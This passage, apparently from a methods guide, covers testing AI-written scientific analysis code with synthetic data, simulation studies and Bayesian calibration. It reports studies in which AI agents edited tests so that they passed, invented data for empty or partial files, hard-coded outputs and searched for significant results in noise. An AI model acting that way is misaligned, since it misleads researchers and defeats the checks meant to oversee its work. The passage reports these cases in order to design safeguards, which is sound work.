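Whoever writes the analysis should not know the true values, especially if it is a language model. Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, cites an experiment in which software tests contradicted the task, so that a correct solution would fail them. The strongest model still passed the tests in 54% of the tasks, for example by modifying the tests. The tester should keep the parameters and the comparison code where the agent can neither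 read nor change them. Column names such as "true_effect" reveal the answer, and a round value such as 0.5 is easier to guess than 0.437.

Girshovitz, Zeltzer and Gilad-Bachrach (2026), in *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines*, built this separation into ARA, a system that turns a question about cause and effect into an analysis script. One agent drafts a study protocol and another criticises it until they agree. Other agents then use the protocol to write a generator for data with the same column names and types as the real data. The generator produces a baseline dataset that satisfies the method's assumptions and up to three more that each violate an assumption. For instance, if the method assumes that two groups would have followed parallel trends without the treatment, their trends diverge in one dataset. The generator can also produce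 data in which the treatment has no effect.

The agents that write the script have no access to the generator's parameters. A script passes if it recovers the planted effect and its diagnostics detect the planted violations. Otherwise, a repair agent revises it, for up to 12 rounds.

Girshovitz and colleagues tried ARA on 33 observational studies and compared it with a single script that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote directly from the question. ARA's estimates were closer to the benchmark's when the question was precise, with a scaled error of 30% against 39%, but the single script's were closer when it was vague. The single script gave one confidence interval on the wrong side of zero in 66 attempts and ARA gave none, which is too few to show a difference. ARA failed to give an interval more often, in 11 of 33 cases against 7 for precise questions and in 13 against 5 for vague ones. Some of ARA's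 failures were crashes, and in others it had flagged a real obstacle, such as the data lacking a variable that the method needed. An ARA run cost about $12, compared with 15 cents for the single script.

These results provide little evidence about whether passing a synthetic test predicts a correct answer on real data, because ARA also delivered scripts that used up their 12 rounds without ever passing, and the study does not score them separately. In any laboratory that uses a similar loop, a script may also fit the test without being correct after several rounds of feedback from the same datasets. The tester can guard against this by running the script once, at the end, on a dataset with new parameters.

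### Data with no effect

If the tester sets the true effect τ to zero, any effect the script reports is a false positive. With 80% of treated cells and 20% of control cells in batch B, the script without the batch adjustment reports an effect of 0.6, even though the drug has no effect.

Researchers can also make null data by shuffling real data. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* to test agents instead of finished scripts. They took 11 public datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and made a null version of each by shuffling every column independently. GPT-5.2-Codex analysed the real and the null version of each dataset 100 times, with changes that shouldn't matter, such as renamed columns or a leading remark in the prompt. It answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

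A "yes" had to pass two checks. The average answer on the real data had to lie reliably above 50, and the answers on real and null data had to be clearly different. Rewolinski and colleagues measured the second with the overlap of the two distributions,

OVL = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_null(x)) dx,

which is 0 when the distributions are entirely separate and 1 when they are identical. They required a value below 0.2.

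Five datasets passed both checks. Five failed both, and in those the agent's average answer was "no", so it had not claimed anything false. The eleventh, about schools, passed the first check and failed the second. Its average answer was 55.8, higher than the 53.5 for a mortgage dataset that passed both. But the schools data had an overlap of 0.28 with its null version, compared with 0.10 for the mortgage data, so the agent's lean towards "yes" on the schools data depended less on the data itself. A user who ran the agent once could have got a "yes" on any of the 11 datasets.

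Rewolinski and colleagues read the analyses that had found strong effects in pure noise and saw that the agent had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. Asking the agent how sure it was didn't help much. On null data, its predictions of how often a rerun would give a more positive answer had a correlation of only 0.18 with the actual frequency.

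They also checked the checks on data with a known amount of signal. They fitted a regression to each dataset, kept its predictions as the signal, and added noise with variance

noise variance = signal variance × (1 − s) / s,

where s is the share of the total variance that the signal explains. At s = 0.1 the noise has nine times the variance of the signal, and at s = 0.01 it has 99 times. The agent's answers generally rose with s, as they should. In the two datasets where they fell, the question asked about an effect in the opposite direction.

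Shuffling can destroy the structure that would have exposed a fault. If the tester shuffles every column independently, treatment is no longer correlated with batch, so the script that drops the batch adjustment still returns the correct answer of zero. If the tester shuffles treatment labels across single cells, every sample becomes a mixture of treated and untreated cells, so the test does not catch a script that wrongly counts cells as independent replicates. Zhou describes an AI pipeline that shuffled one series in time 1,000 times to judge whether two measurements of a star system's polarised light were linked with a delay. Shuffling removes the resemblance between neighbouring values in such a series, so this method can underestimate how likely a link is to arise by chance.

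Shuffling whole samples within each site would keep the structure of the blood-cell study, but four samples allow only four arrangements, including the original. A simulated null with more samples is better here. Data with a known effect are still needed, because a script that returns zero for everything passes every null test. So does a script that uses natural logarithms instead of base 2, because this error multiplies each effect by 0.69, which leaves an effect of zero unchanged.

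### Signals planted in real data

A tester can also plant an effect in real measurements, so that the noise, gaps and instrument quirks are real and only the effect is artificial. *Data-based RNA-seq simulations by binomial thinning* (Gerard, 2020) does this for RNA counts by keeping each counted RNA copy with a chosen probability and discarding the rest. To plant an effect of 0.5 on the log2 scale, the tester keeps the copies in one group of cells with probability 2^−0.5, or about 0.71, and leaves the other group unchanged. Gerard found the resulting data more realistic than data simulated from a theoretical model, and showed that the choice between the two can change the conclusions of a study that compares methods.

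The starting data must not already contain an effect, or the script will return the sum of that effect and the added one. The blood-cell laboratory could take its two untreated samples, split the cells of each at random into "treated" and "control" halves, and thin the control halves. The script should then find 0.5 despite real noise and a real difference between sites. But both halves of a sample come from the same donor, so this test contains no variation between donors and cannot show that the standard errors are right.

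Genomics researchers plant mutations in sequencing data to test variant callers, the programs that look for mutations, because few human genomes have a complete enough list of known mutations to test them on. The standard planting tool, BamSurgeon, edits real reads (short stretches of sequenced DNA) and then matches them to the reference genome again. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues) includes a case study of HelixForge, a replacement that the company MinosAI developed with coding agents. HelixForge edits the reads without matching them a second time.

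That step gives edited reads an unusual pattern of mapping quality, a score for how certain a read's placement is. In the case study, about 1,971 reads per run carried the pattern with BamSurgeon, nearly all the reads it had edited, compared with 0.4 per run with HelixForge. A variant caller that responds to the pattern could find planted mutations even if it is poor at finding real ones.

The developers compared HelixForge with BamSurgeon on 100 single-letter changes and 5 small insertions or deletions, using the same stretch of one person's chromosome 20 and the same seeds. HelixForge took 27 seconds and BamSurgeon took 1,610. The share of reads carrying a mutation differed from the requested share by an average of 0.034 with HelixForge and 0.076 with BamSurgeon. Even with HelixForge, the requested share is therefore a slightly inaccurate answer key, and the data cannot support a test that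 requires a caller to get the share right to within 0.01. The comparison covers one donor and one region, the developers ran it themselves, and the source code is not public.

An early version of HelixForge mishandled overlapping insertions and deletions, and produced genomes that looked plausible but were incorrect. The developers then made the program stop with an error whenever it could not place an edit safely. In another case, a check showed an imbalance between the two DNA strands, and the agents began changing the program. But the imbalance came from the check, which covered only a subset of the reads. A synthetic test can fail because of a fault in the script, the generator or the comparison, and an agent told to make the test pass may change the wrong one.

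### Exact solutions for numerical solvers

Some research code has no treatment effect to recover. A solver, for example, computes how heat spreads or a chemical diffuses by solving an equation approximately on a grid. The tester can still build a problem with a known answer by choosing a solution first and then calculating which problem it solves. Engineers call this the method of manufactured solutions.

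Suppose the solver handles the equation −u″ = f between 0 and 1, with u equal to zero at both ends. The tester picks u = sin(πx). Differentiating twice shows that f must be π² sin(πx). The tester gives the solver this f and compares its output with sin(πx).

The output won't match the known answer exactly, because the grid is an approximation, but the error should shrink as the grid gets finer. For the standard method, halving the grid spacing should cut the error to a quarter. The largest error is 0.0083 with a spacing of 0.1 and 0.0021 with a spacing of 0.05. If the error only halves, the code probably approximates some part of the problem too crudely, often the boundary. If the error stops shrinking, the code is solving a different equation. Checking the rate is a stricter test than checking a single error, since 0.0083 might pass as good enough whatever its cause.

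A manufactured solution can't show that the equation is correct. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026), an agent implemented a physical model from a published paper and copied its equation, which omitted a term for defects that disappear. A tester who built a manufactured solution from the same equation would still have seen the error fall by the expected factor of four each time.

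### When the generator shares the mistake

The article on *Splatter* likewise warns that a simulation written to evaluate a method can rest on that method's assumptions. Suppose the generator plants an effect of 0.5 by multiplying activity by e^0.5, and the script takes natural logarithms. The script returns 0.5 and passes, even though the specification requires base-2 logarithms, in which the planted effect is 0.72. Or suppose the generator draws every cell independently, with no deviation u for the sample. A script that wrongly counts cells as replicates will then still report correct standard errors for the synthetic data.

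This becomes more likely when one language model writes both programs, because it will probably resolve any ambiguity in the specification the same way both times. Nearly all the Codex agents in Gao and Xiao's experiment resolved ambiguity the same way. Keeping the true values secret doesn't help, because the two programs would still share an interpretation of the specification.

Part of the remedy is to have a different author write the generator from the specification alone. In Zhou's pipeline, an analysis agent produces the synthetic data with existing tools before a separate agent writes new code. A model from another company reviews that code, because Zhou conjectures that models from the same family may have the same blind spots.

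The tester can also check the generator without any of the analysis code. In the worked example, averaging one gene over the four groups of cells in a spreadsheet should give 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5. This check takes a few minutes and would reveal a wrong logarithm base, because an effect of 0.5 would appear as 0.72. To check the deviation u, the tester compares the averages of samples in the same group and batch. These should differ by more than the noise from single cells would explain. A generator is usually far shorter than the script it tests, so it may be the one piece of code worth reading line by line.

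### How closely simulators match real cells

Even a correct generator may produce data that are too clean. Crowell, Morillo Leonardo and colleagues (2023), in *The shaky foundations of simulating single-cell RNA sequencing data*, compared 16 simulators with real data from 12 published datasets. ZINB-WaVE, scDesign2 and muscat performed best overall. Splatter, by far the most common choice in the benchmark studies they looked at, ranked in the middle on most measures. The simulators were generally worse at reproducing relations between cells. The overall structure of batches and cell types, which tests of batch correction depend on, was among the features they reproduced least well.

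Most of the simulators could produce more than one group of cells only if the user made up the differences between groups. The few that estimated those differences from real data provided no ground truth, because nobody had chosen the differences. A tester therefore has to give up some realism to get a known answer.

Methods that group cells into types also scored consistently higher on simulated than on real data, and their ranking on simulated data was a poor guide to their ranking on real data. Scores for batch correction methods were closer to those on real data but still too high. A more realistic simulator didn't guarantee a more reliable comparison. Muscat was among the best at reproducing real data, yet its rankings of methods were inconsistent with those from real data. The most faithful ranking of batch correction methods came from SPsimSeq, which was mediocre at reproducing real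 data.

Newer simulators do better. *Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single‐Cell Data Analysis* compares scDesign3 with Splatter and with scGPT, a large neural network trained on single-cell data. Of the three, scDesign3 gave the best results with and without batch effects, and it reproduced the real data's correlations between genes more closely than scGPT did.

How realistic the simulated data must be depends on what the laboratory wants to conclude. A script that drops the batch adjustment is wrong by 0.6 in both crude and realistic data, so even a poor simulator will expose it. But results from a poor simulator don't justify claiming that a correction method will work well on the laboratory's own cells.

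The realism of simulated data can be measured. Crowell and colleagues computed summaries of each dataset, such as the total count per cell, the share of genes detected in a cell and the correlation between cells, and compared the real and simulated values. One of their measures was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of real cells but only 5% of simulated cells have fewer than 1,000 counts, the statistic is at least 0.25. Many of the summaries were redundant, so one for genes, a few for cells and several for the overall structure may be enough. Computing them within each batch and cell type is also useful.

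A simulator fitted to a dataset should be tested on data that was not used to fit it. Sun, Song and colleagues (2021) fitted their simulator, scDesign2, to half of the real cells and compared its output with the other half. *A benchmark study of simulation methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data* used the same kind of split with 12 simulators and 35 datasets. Comparing the two real halves gives a useful baseline, since no simulator can be expected to match one half more closely than the other half does.

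Some irregularities are better added by hand, because the specification defines how the code should handle them. For the blood cells, these include a gene with exactly 10 counts in two samples, a cell type with 19 cells in one sample, and an identifier that appears twice. No tester will anticipate every irregularity, and in the case studies that Li and colleagues collected, real data repeatedly contained edge cases that were absent from the simulated data.

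### Invented values in place of missing input

The deleted file in the fault table is a realistic test, because agents often respond to missing data by making some up. Yang, Liu and Xu (2026), in *SciIntegrity-Bench*, gave seven models tasks that nobody could complete honestly. All seven invented data in each of the three tasks that came with an empty data file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a file with nine column headings and no rows. It reported loading 2,400 rows, gave an average bearing temperature, and drew up a maintenance schedule for machines that did not exist.

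Some models disclosed that they had invented data. Yang and colleagues also tested a prompt without the pressure to complete the task, and the share of runs with undisclosed invented data fell from 20.6% to 3.2%. The share with any invented data hardly changed, at 57.1% and 55.6% according to Zhou, so the agents mainly disclosed more rather than inventing less.

Invented values can be hard to recognise in the final result. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) includes a run in which an agent working on a meta-analysis could not read tables published as images. It reconstructed the missing averages from assumed baselines and reported a pooled effect of −2.55 with a p-value of 0.047. The study describes such cases as rare. In *PRBench* (2026), agents reproducing physics papers ran into errors in their simulations and produced correctly formatted output files containing hard-coded values,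 fitted curves or the results of simpler formulas.

An incomplete file is more likely to mislead an AI agent than a missing one. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four models 2,100 times on tasks in which a tool was set to fail. The models stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 15.3% of the runs where the tool denied access and 38.3% of those where it returned only part of the data. One agent reported a total revenue of 32,000, which was the sum of half the rows, when the answer was 48,750. Kaynar and colleagues count this as fabrication, although the agent invented nothing and had only failed to notice that rows were missing.

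An instruction never to make up values lowered the overall rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but did nothing for partial data. Adding a second model to supervise the agent, along with code that compared the answer with the tools' output, lowered the overall rate to 10.8%, but the rate for partial data only to 32.1%. That comparison can miss partial data because a sum over half the rows still matches the rows the agent received. The four models are not among the strongest of late 2026, so other models may have lower rates, but a simple count works as a check with any model. The blood-cell script should check that there are 8,000 cells, 2,000 in each sample, and stop if there aren't.

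Test data can also leak into real results. Zhou's pipeline gives synthetic observations a marked identifier, and a validator rejects any reported number that comes from them, directly or through later calculations. The blood-cell laboratory could start every synthetic cell identifier with "SYN" and have a separate program block the release of any results table that depends on such cells. The analysis script should process synthetic cells the same way as real ones. If it had a special branch for test data, the tests would not check the code used on real data.

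Labels don't help against data that the agent invents during a real run, because that data will have real-looking names. To catch it, the laboratory can record a checksum (a short code calculated from a file's contents) for each raw file when it arrives, and have the separate program confirm that the script read those files and no others. The laboratory can also search the code for signs of invented data. Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), in *From FAIR to AWARE*, describe climate-analysis agents that responded to failed downloads by filling variables named like model output with random numbers. An automatic code check now blocks that pattern and has caught real cases. The group has also banned synthetic fallbacks, so a tool that cannot reach its source must report a failure and name what is missing.

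Searching for suspicious words is less reliable than checking what the code does. Zhou planted 14 fabrications in a set of analysis tools. A scan for phrases that often accompany invented values stopped six of the eight fabrications that contained such a phrase and none of the other six. Zhou's checks send code that uses random-number generators to a reviewer instead of blocking it, because many of these generators have a legitimate use. In the blood-cell script, the embedding may need random numbers, but the five steps that produce the treatment effects never do, so the laboratory can ban them in those steps.

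## Measuring recovery, coverage and calibration over many simulations

A test on one synthetic dataset can't reliably distinguish a correct script from a faulty one. As *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out, a 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value even when nothing is wrong. A faulty script whose intervals are too wide misses less often, so it is more likely than a correct script to pass the test on any single dataset.

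The tester can learn how a script usually behaves by running the generator many times with the same parameters but new random draws. The script analyses each dataset, and the tester compares the resulting estimates and intervals with the true effect.

### Bias, error and coverage

Let τ be the true effect, τ̂ᵢ the script's estimate from dataset i, and R the number of datasets. Then

bias = (1/R) Σ (τ̂ᵢ − τ),

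root mean squared error = √[(1/R) Σ (τ̂ᵢ − τ)²],

coverage = the share of the R intervals that contain τ.

Bias is the average error, so overestimates and underestimates cancel. The root mean squared error also reflects the scatter of the estimates, since its square equals the squared bias plus the variance. Neither measure uses the standard errors that the script reports. To test those, researchers can check coverage or compare the average reported standard error with the standard deviation of the R estimates.

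All of these are themselves estimates from a limited number of datasets. Their uncertainty is the Monte Carlo error. For the coverage of a correct 95% interval it is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / R),

which is 2.2 percentage points with 100 datasets and 0.7 with 1,000. A correct script will therefore usually show a coverage between about 91% and 99% in the smaller test, and between 93.6% and 96.4% in the larger one. For bias, the Monte Carlo error is the standard deviation of the estimates divided by √R.

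Even statisticians often leave out Monte Carlo error. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017) reviews 100 simulation studies from one volume of a medical statistics journal, and 93 of them did not mention it.

Coverage is an insensitive test for bias. If the estimates are biased by a quarter of a standard error, coverage falls only from 95% to 94.3%, a drop too small to distinguish reliably from chance with 1,000 datasets. The estimated bias from the same datasets would be about eight times its Monte Carlo error, so it is worth computing both bias and coverage.

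### Cells counted as replicates

Consider one gene in a simplified version of the blood-cell study, with five treated and five untreated samples, 1,000 cells per sample and no batch effects. The drug's true effect is 0.5. A cell's log activity has a total variance of 1. The intraclass correlation ρ, which is the share of that variance that lies between samples, is again 0.01.

Counting cells as independent understates the variance by the factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ given earlier, called the design effect. Hafner, Sturm and colleagues (2025) derive it in *Single-cell differential expression analysis between conditions within nested settings*. Here it is 1 + 999 × 0.01 = 10.99. A script with this fault reports a standard error of √(2/5,000) = 0.020, but the standard deviation of its estimates is 0.066, or 3.3 times as large.

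The script's interval extends 1.96 reported standard errors on either side of the estimate, which equals 0.59 true standard errors. A normally distributed estimate falls within that distance of the true value about 45% of the time, so the "95%" interval has about 45% coverage.

The table gives the values that theory predicts for this script, a correct one and three others. The reported standard errors are root-mean-square averages.

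| Script | Bias | Root mean squared error | Reported standard error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with samples as replicates | 0 | 0.066 | 0.066 | 95% |
| Cells as replicates | 0 | 0.066 | 0.020 | 45% |
| Multiplier of 1.96 instead of 2.31 | 0 | 0.066 | 0.066 | 91% |
| Standard deviation between samples reported as the standard error | 0 | 0.066 | 0.105 | 99% |
| Natural logarithms | −0.153 | 0.160 | 0.046 | 17% |

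A tester who checks only recovery (whether the estimates centre on the true effect) will pass the script that counts cells as replicates, however many datasets they use, because its estimates are the same as the correct script's. By checking coverage, the tester can detect the error with few datasets, since about nine of 20 intervals contain the true effect instead of 19.

Detecting the wrong multiplier takes more simulated datasets. With ten samples and eight degrees of freedom, the correct multiplier is 2.31. If a script uses 1.96 instead, coverage falls to 91.4%. The difference from 95% may not be clear with 100 datasets, but it will be with 1,000. In the actual blood-cell study, with four samples and one degree of freedom, the same mistake would cut coverage to 70%.

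Shrinking the synthetic data to save time can hide the replicate fault. With 100 cells per sample instead of 1,000, the faulty script's coverage is about 84%. If the generator makes cells independent, coverage is 95%. According to *A practical solution to pseudoreplication bias in single-cell studies*, papers that evaluated tools for single-cell data had all simulated cells as independent.

When the drug has no effect, coverage of 45% means that 55% of tests are significant at the 5% level. *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression* describes a simulation in which replicates differed from one another but there was no systematic difference between groups. Methods that ignored the replicates wrongly reported hundreds of genes as changed. The blood-cell specification avoids this by adding up the counts within each sample. Hafner and colleagues found that, on individual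 datasets, specialised single-cell methods offered no advantage over standard methods applied to such sums.

One synthetic dataset with 10,000 genes gives 10,000 intervals. If the generator draws each gene independently, the coverage of those intervals is as informative about this fault as coverage across 10,000 datasets with one gene each. But if the genes vary together, as real ones do, the formula for the Monte Carlo error underestimates it. Testing for a fault that affects every gene at once, such as a mislabelled sample, still requires separate datasets.

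### Repetitions that are not independent

A script that sets its own random seed can ruin the test by making the simulated datasets repeat. Suppose the generator and the script run in the same session and share one stream of random numbers, and the script sets the seed to 42 each time it starts. If the script then uses the same number of random draws on every run, it always leaves the stream at the same point, and the generator continues from there. The second dataset and all later ones are therefore identical, so 1,000 repetitions contain only two distinct datasets.

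To detect this, *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* suggests running the program twice and displaying the state of the random-number generator before the first run and after each run. If the first run changes the state and the second doesn't, the program is resetting the seed. Generating and saving all the datasets before the script runs avoids the problem.

The tester should also count the runs that return no estimate. A script is likely to fail on unusual datasets, so the coverage among the remaining runs may make it look more reliable than it is. If the tester is looking for very small biases, even 1% of runs missing can matter.

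### An agent that chooses the analysis

Coverage is a property of a fixed script. If an agent chooses which analysis to report after seeing the data, the reported results can have incorrect coverage even when every script it might write has correct coverage. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data in which all effects were zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% (Claude Opus 5.5) and 98% of the time, and GPT-6.1-Sol reached 88%.

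Some agents corrected their p-values for the number of analyses they had tried. That did not solve the problem, because the set of analyses they corrected for also depended on the data.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose rerunning the agent on subsamples of the data to see whether it picks the same analysis more often when the result looks favourable. Let λ be the probability that it picks the analysis when the p-value is at most α, divided by the probability that it picks it at all. By Bayes' rule,

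P(p ≤ α, given that the agent picked the analysis) = λα.

Multiplying the reported p-value by λ corrects for the choice. With λ = 2, for example, a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06. In simulations, this brought the false-positive rate close to 5%. The correction requires many agent runs and assumes that the agent's pattern of selection is stable. A laboratory that can specify its analysis in advance can address the problem with fewer resources by freezing the script before seeing the real data.

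### Simulation-based calibration

Bayesian code needs a different test. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing what the analyst believes about a parameter before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior, which describes what to believe afterwards. The code usually represents the posterior with thousands of random draws generated by a program called a sampler.

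A correct 95% posterior interval need not contain a particular true value in 95% of datasets. The prior pulls estimates towards its centre, so coverage is too high for true values near the centre and too low for distant ones. It is right only on average over the prior. The true value therefore has to vary from one dataset to the next, as it does in the procedure that Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) present in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*:

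1. Draw a true value θ from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset from the model, using θ.
3. Run the code on this dataset to get L posterior draws.
4. Count how many of the L draws are smaller than θ. This count is the rank of θ, from 0 to L.
5. Repeat the first four steps N times and test whether all ranks are equally common.

The ranks should be uniform because, for a given dataset, the true values that could have produced it follow the posterior. If the code is correct, θ and the L draws all come from that posterior, so θ is equally likely to land in any of the L + 1 positions.

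With 99 draws per dataset, there are 100 possible ranks. Pairing neighbouring ranks gives a histogram with 50 bars. With 1,000 datasets, each bar has an expected height of 20, which is about what Talts and colleagues recommend. If the ranks are uniform, 99% of the bars should fall between roughly 10 and 32.

The shape of the histogram suggests what is wrong:

| Shape | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Flat, within chance variation | No sign of a fault |
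| High at both ends (∪) | The posterior is too narrow, so the code is overconfident |
| High in the middle (∩) | The posterior is too wide |
| Sloping up towards high ranks | The posterior draws are too low |
| Sloping down towards high ranks | The posterior draws are too high |
| Spikes at the two extreme ranks | Successive draws resemble each other |

Spikes can appear even when the posterior is right. Most samplers produce each draw by modifying the previous one, so 1,000 draws may contain only as much information as 100 independent ones. In that case the tester should keep only every tenth draw before computing ranks.

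Talts and colleagues demonstrated the ∪ shape with an easy mistake to make. Their generator drew a regression coefficient from a prior with a standard deviation of 10, but the program under test used a prior with a standard deviation of 1. A Bayesian version of the script that counts cells as replicates would also produce a ∪. If the prior has little influence, about 55% of the true values would fall in the outermost 5% of ranks.

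Running the code hundreds of times takes a lot of computation, but the runs are independent and can run in parallel. Talts and colleagues' examples used 1,000 or 10,000 datasets each and took at most a few hours on computing clusters. A few datasets are enough to find major faults.

### Code that ignores its data

If a bug makes the sampler ignore the data and return draws from the prior, the code passes simulation-based calibration. The true value also comes from the prior, so its rank among the draws is uniform. Many researchers believed that simulation-based calibration could never detect this fault.

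In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) showed that it can if the tester also ranks a quantity that depends on the data. They recommend the joint likelihood, the probability (or probability density) of the whole dataset for given parameter values. The tester computes it once with the true value and once with each posterior draw, then ranks the results as before.

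A small example shows why this works. Suppose μ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the dataset is a single measurement with mean μ and variance 1. Because the true μ produced the measurement, it tends to fit the measurement better than a random draw from the prior does, and it has the higher likelihood about 70% of the time. Compared with a draw from the correct posterior, it has the higher likelihood 50% of the time. Code that ignores the data draws from the prior, so the ranks of the likelihood are too high.

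Modrák and colleagues tested a similar model with three data points. Using the likelihood, they detected code that ignored all the data after a handful of simulated datasets, and code that ignored only one point after about 20. When the code ignored one of 20 points, as an off-by-one error might cause it to do, the joint likelihood showed only a small discrepancy after 1,000 datasets. The likelihood of the ignored point alone revealed the fault much sooner. A tester who suspects the code that reads the data can therefore add likelihoods for parts of the data, such as the first and last rows.

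Some errors are slow to show up in the likelihood. Modrák and colleagues wrote three versions of a model for a list of increasing proportions that sum to 1, a problem discussed on a user forum for Stan, a language for Bayesian models. In one version, the correction for a change of variables had an exponent that was off by one. The results were only somewhat biased, so an informal look would probably have missed the problem. It showed up quickly in the ranks of the smallest proportion and of the prior density, but took much longer to show up in the ranks of the likelihood of the data.

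Their default is to rank every parameter, the joint likelihood and a few quantities that matter for the study. Each additional quantity increases the chance of a false alarm, so a long list needs a stricter threshold.

### An agent's rewrite of a Bayesian package

A case study collected by Li and colleagues shows what calibration can add to other checks. The developers had GPT-5.2 translate bayesm, an R package for Bayesian models of consumer choice, into Rust. The translation, bayesm-rs, met their criterion that average parameter values differ from the original's by no more than 0.25 posterior standard deviations. The agents then added two extensions, and neither was correct at first.

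One extension added samplers that use the slope of the posterior to guide their moves, including the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), which automatically sets how far to travel before each draw. On a choice model with four coefficients, the NUTS averages differed from those of the standard sampler by at most 0.095 standard deviations. The usual convergence diagnostics, which check whether separate runs agree and contain enough independent information, were also good.

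However, simulation-based calibration produced a sloping histogram of ranks for a covariance parameter, which describes how preferences vary across customers. The code was building the sampler's path incorrectly. The comparison of averages had missed the resulting bias because it did not cover that parameter. After the developers corrected the path, the ranks were consistent with a uniform distribution.

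The same extension had another fault that convergence diagnostics did catch. The sampler needs an estimate of each parameter's variance to choose its step sizes, but a function returned one divided by the variance. The sampler therefore took its smallest steps where it needed the largest. In a model of count data, one parameter's posterior was about nine times as wide as the others, and 4,000 NUTS draws contained as much information as 24 independent ones. The choice model had run without trouble because its parameters' posteriors all had similar widths and an automatic step-size adjustment compensated for the fault. Test data should therefore include parameters on very different scales.

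The other extension was a translation of bayesm.HART, which uses decision trees to predict customers' preferences from their characteristics. On data from 946 bank customers, the translation's predictions correlated at 0.991 with the original program's. But for 11 of the 14 coefficients, the average across customers was off by more than 0.25 standard deviations, and for one it was off by 1.20.

A high correlation is weak evidence of agreement because adding a constant to all the values, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, doesn't change the correlation. In the blood-cell study, for example, effects in natural logarithms have a correlation of exactly 1 with the correct effects.

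The developers found the HART fault by comparing the coefficients with those from the original program. The original shrinks each coefficient's tree effects towards zero with a strength that depends on that coefficient's scale. The agents had replaced this rule with one fixed number for all coefficients, and the repair restored the rule. Calibration could easily have missed the fault, because a generator whose prior contained the same fixed number would have produced uniform ranks.

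After the repairs, the developers ran simulation-based calibration with 500 to 1,000 datasets per model and found no remaining deviation. This rules out large faults but not small ones, since the coverage of a 95% interval can be estimated from 500 datasets only to within about one percentage point. The published histograms also pool the parameters of each sampler, so an upward slope for one parameter could cancel a downward slope for another. A separate histogram for each parameter avoids this.

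Researchers can also avoid sampler faults by not letting the agent write the sampler. In *AI4BayesCode*, Zou, Jiang and Chen (2026) supply prebuilt versions of algorithms such as NUTS and have the agent write mainly the parts specific to the model. This should prevent errors like the faulty path, but not necessarily the HART fault, which was a wrong choice about the model.

### Calibrated programs with the wrong model

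Simulation-based calibration uses no real data, so it can't show that a model suits the real data. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Calibration, Not Compilation* with 200 faulty Bayesian programs, all of which ran normally. Some used a Poisson distribution for counts that varied more than a Poisson distribution allows.

Unit tests, which checked only that a program ran and returned finite numbers in the right format, caught none of the faults. Used alone, simulation-based calibration flagged 5% of the faulty programs and 5% of the correct ones, so it was no better than chance. Xu and colleagues drew the simulated data from the program under test, and a program with the wrong model can still analyse its own data correctly.

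Posterior predictive checks did much better, catching 56%. They use the fitted model to simulate new data, then compare features such as the spread or the number of zeros with those of the real data. Combining them with sampler diagnostics and a score for predicting data left out of the fit raised detection to 88%, with 2% false alarms, but this combination needs a correct program to compare the score with. Without one, the best combinations caught 62% to 78%.

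Xu and colleagues also asked language models to repair faulty programs whose mistakes were not visible in the code. The language models fixed 46% of the programs when given the calibration results, 36% when told only that the model might be wrong, and 27% when told that all unit tests had passed. The uninformative test results led to fewer repairs than no test results, probably because they implied that there was nothing to fix.

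Simulation-based calibration is more useful when someone writes the generator from the specification, separately from the analysis program. If the specified distribution has more variation than a Poisson distribution but the program uses a Poisson, the program's posteriors will be too narrow for the simulated data, and the histogram will have a ∪ shape. If the specified distribution is Poisson but the real counts vary more, the histogram will be flat, and only a check against the real data can reveal the mistake.

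## Comparing the output with an established implementation

Simulated data have a known answer but only resemble real measurements. For real measurements, a tester can often get an answer from a reference implementation, which is an existing, trusted program that does the same job. The tester gives both programs the same input and checks for parity, meaning that their outputs match exactly or within a stated tolerance.

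Suppose the blood-cell laboratory still has an R script from an earlier study that follows the same specification as the unread Python script. To compare them, the tester keeps the R script and everything it depends on unchanged, compares every field of the output, and traces any disagreement to the first step where the two scripts diverge. Finally, the tester runs the programs that will use the Python script's output.

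### Freezing the reference

The tester records the version of the reference program and its packages, a checksum for each input file, and every setting and seed. Versions matter because a program's defaults can change between them. According to *The impact of package selection and versioning on single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, Seurat reported effects in natural logarithms by default in version 3 and in base-2 logarithms in version 4. A correct script that uses base 2 would therefore appear to overstate every effect by 44% when compared with version 3. Between versions 4 and 5, Seurat's default minimum for reporting an effect fell from 0.25 to 0.1, so version 5 can report more genes from the same data.

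In *Changes in Seurat v4*, Seurat's developers at the Satija Lab mention a new default method for finding similar cells and say that the changes do not harm later results. That may be true for most users, but a tester who wants a close match should still install the old version, which the developers keep available.

Writing out every setting in both scripts is safest, even where a setting equals the default. The tester should also run the reference twice on the same input. If those two runs differ, the tester should not expect the new script to match either of them more closely than they match each other.

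### Comparing every field

The tester lists everything the reference implementation produces, including each column of each table, the number of rows, the missing values and the counts in the log. For each item, the tester writes either an acceptance criterion or a reason for leaving it out of the comparison.

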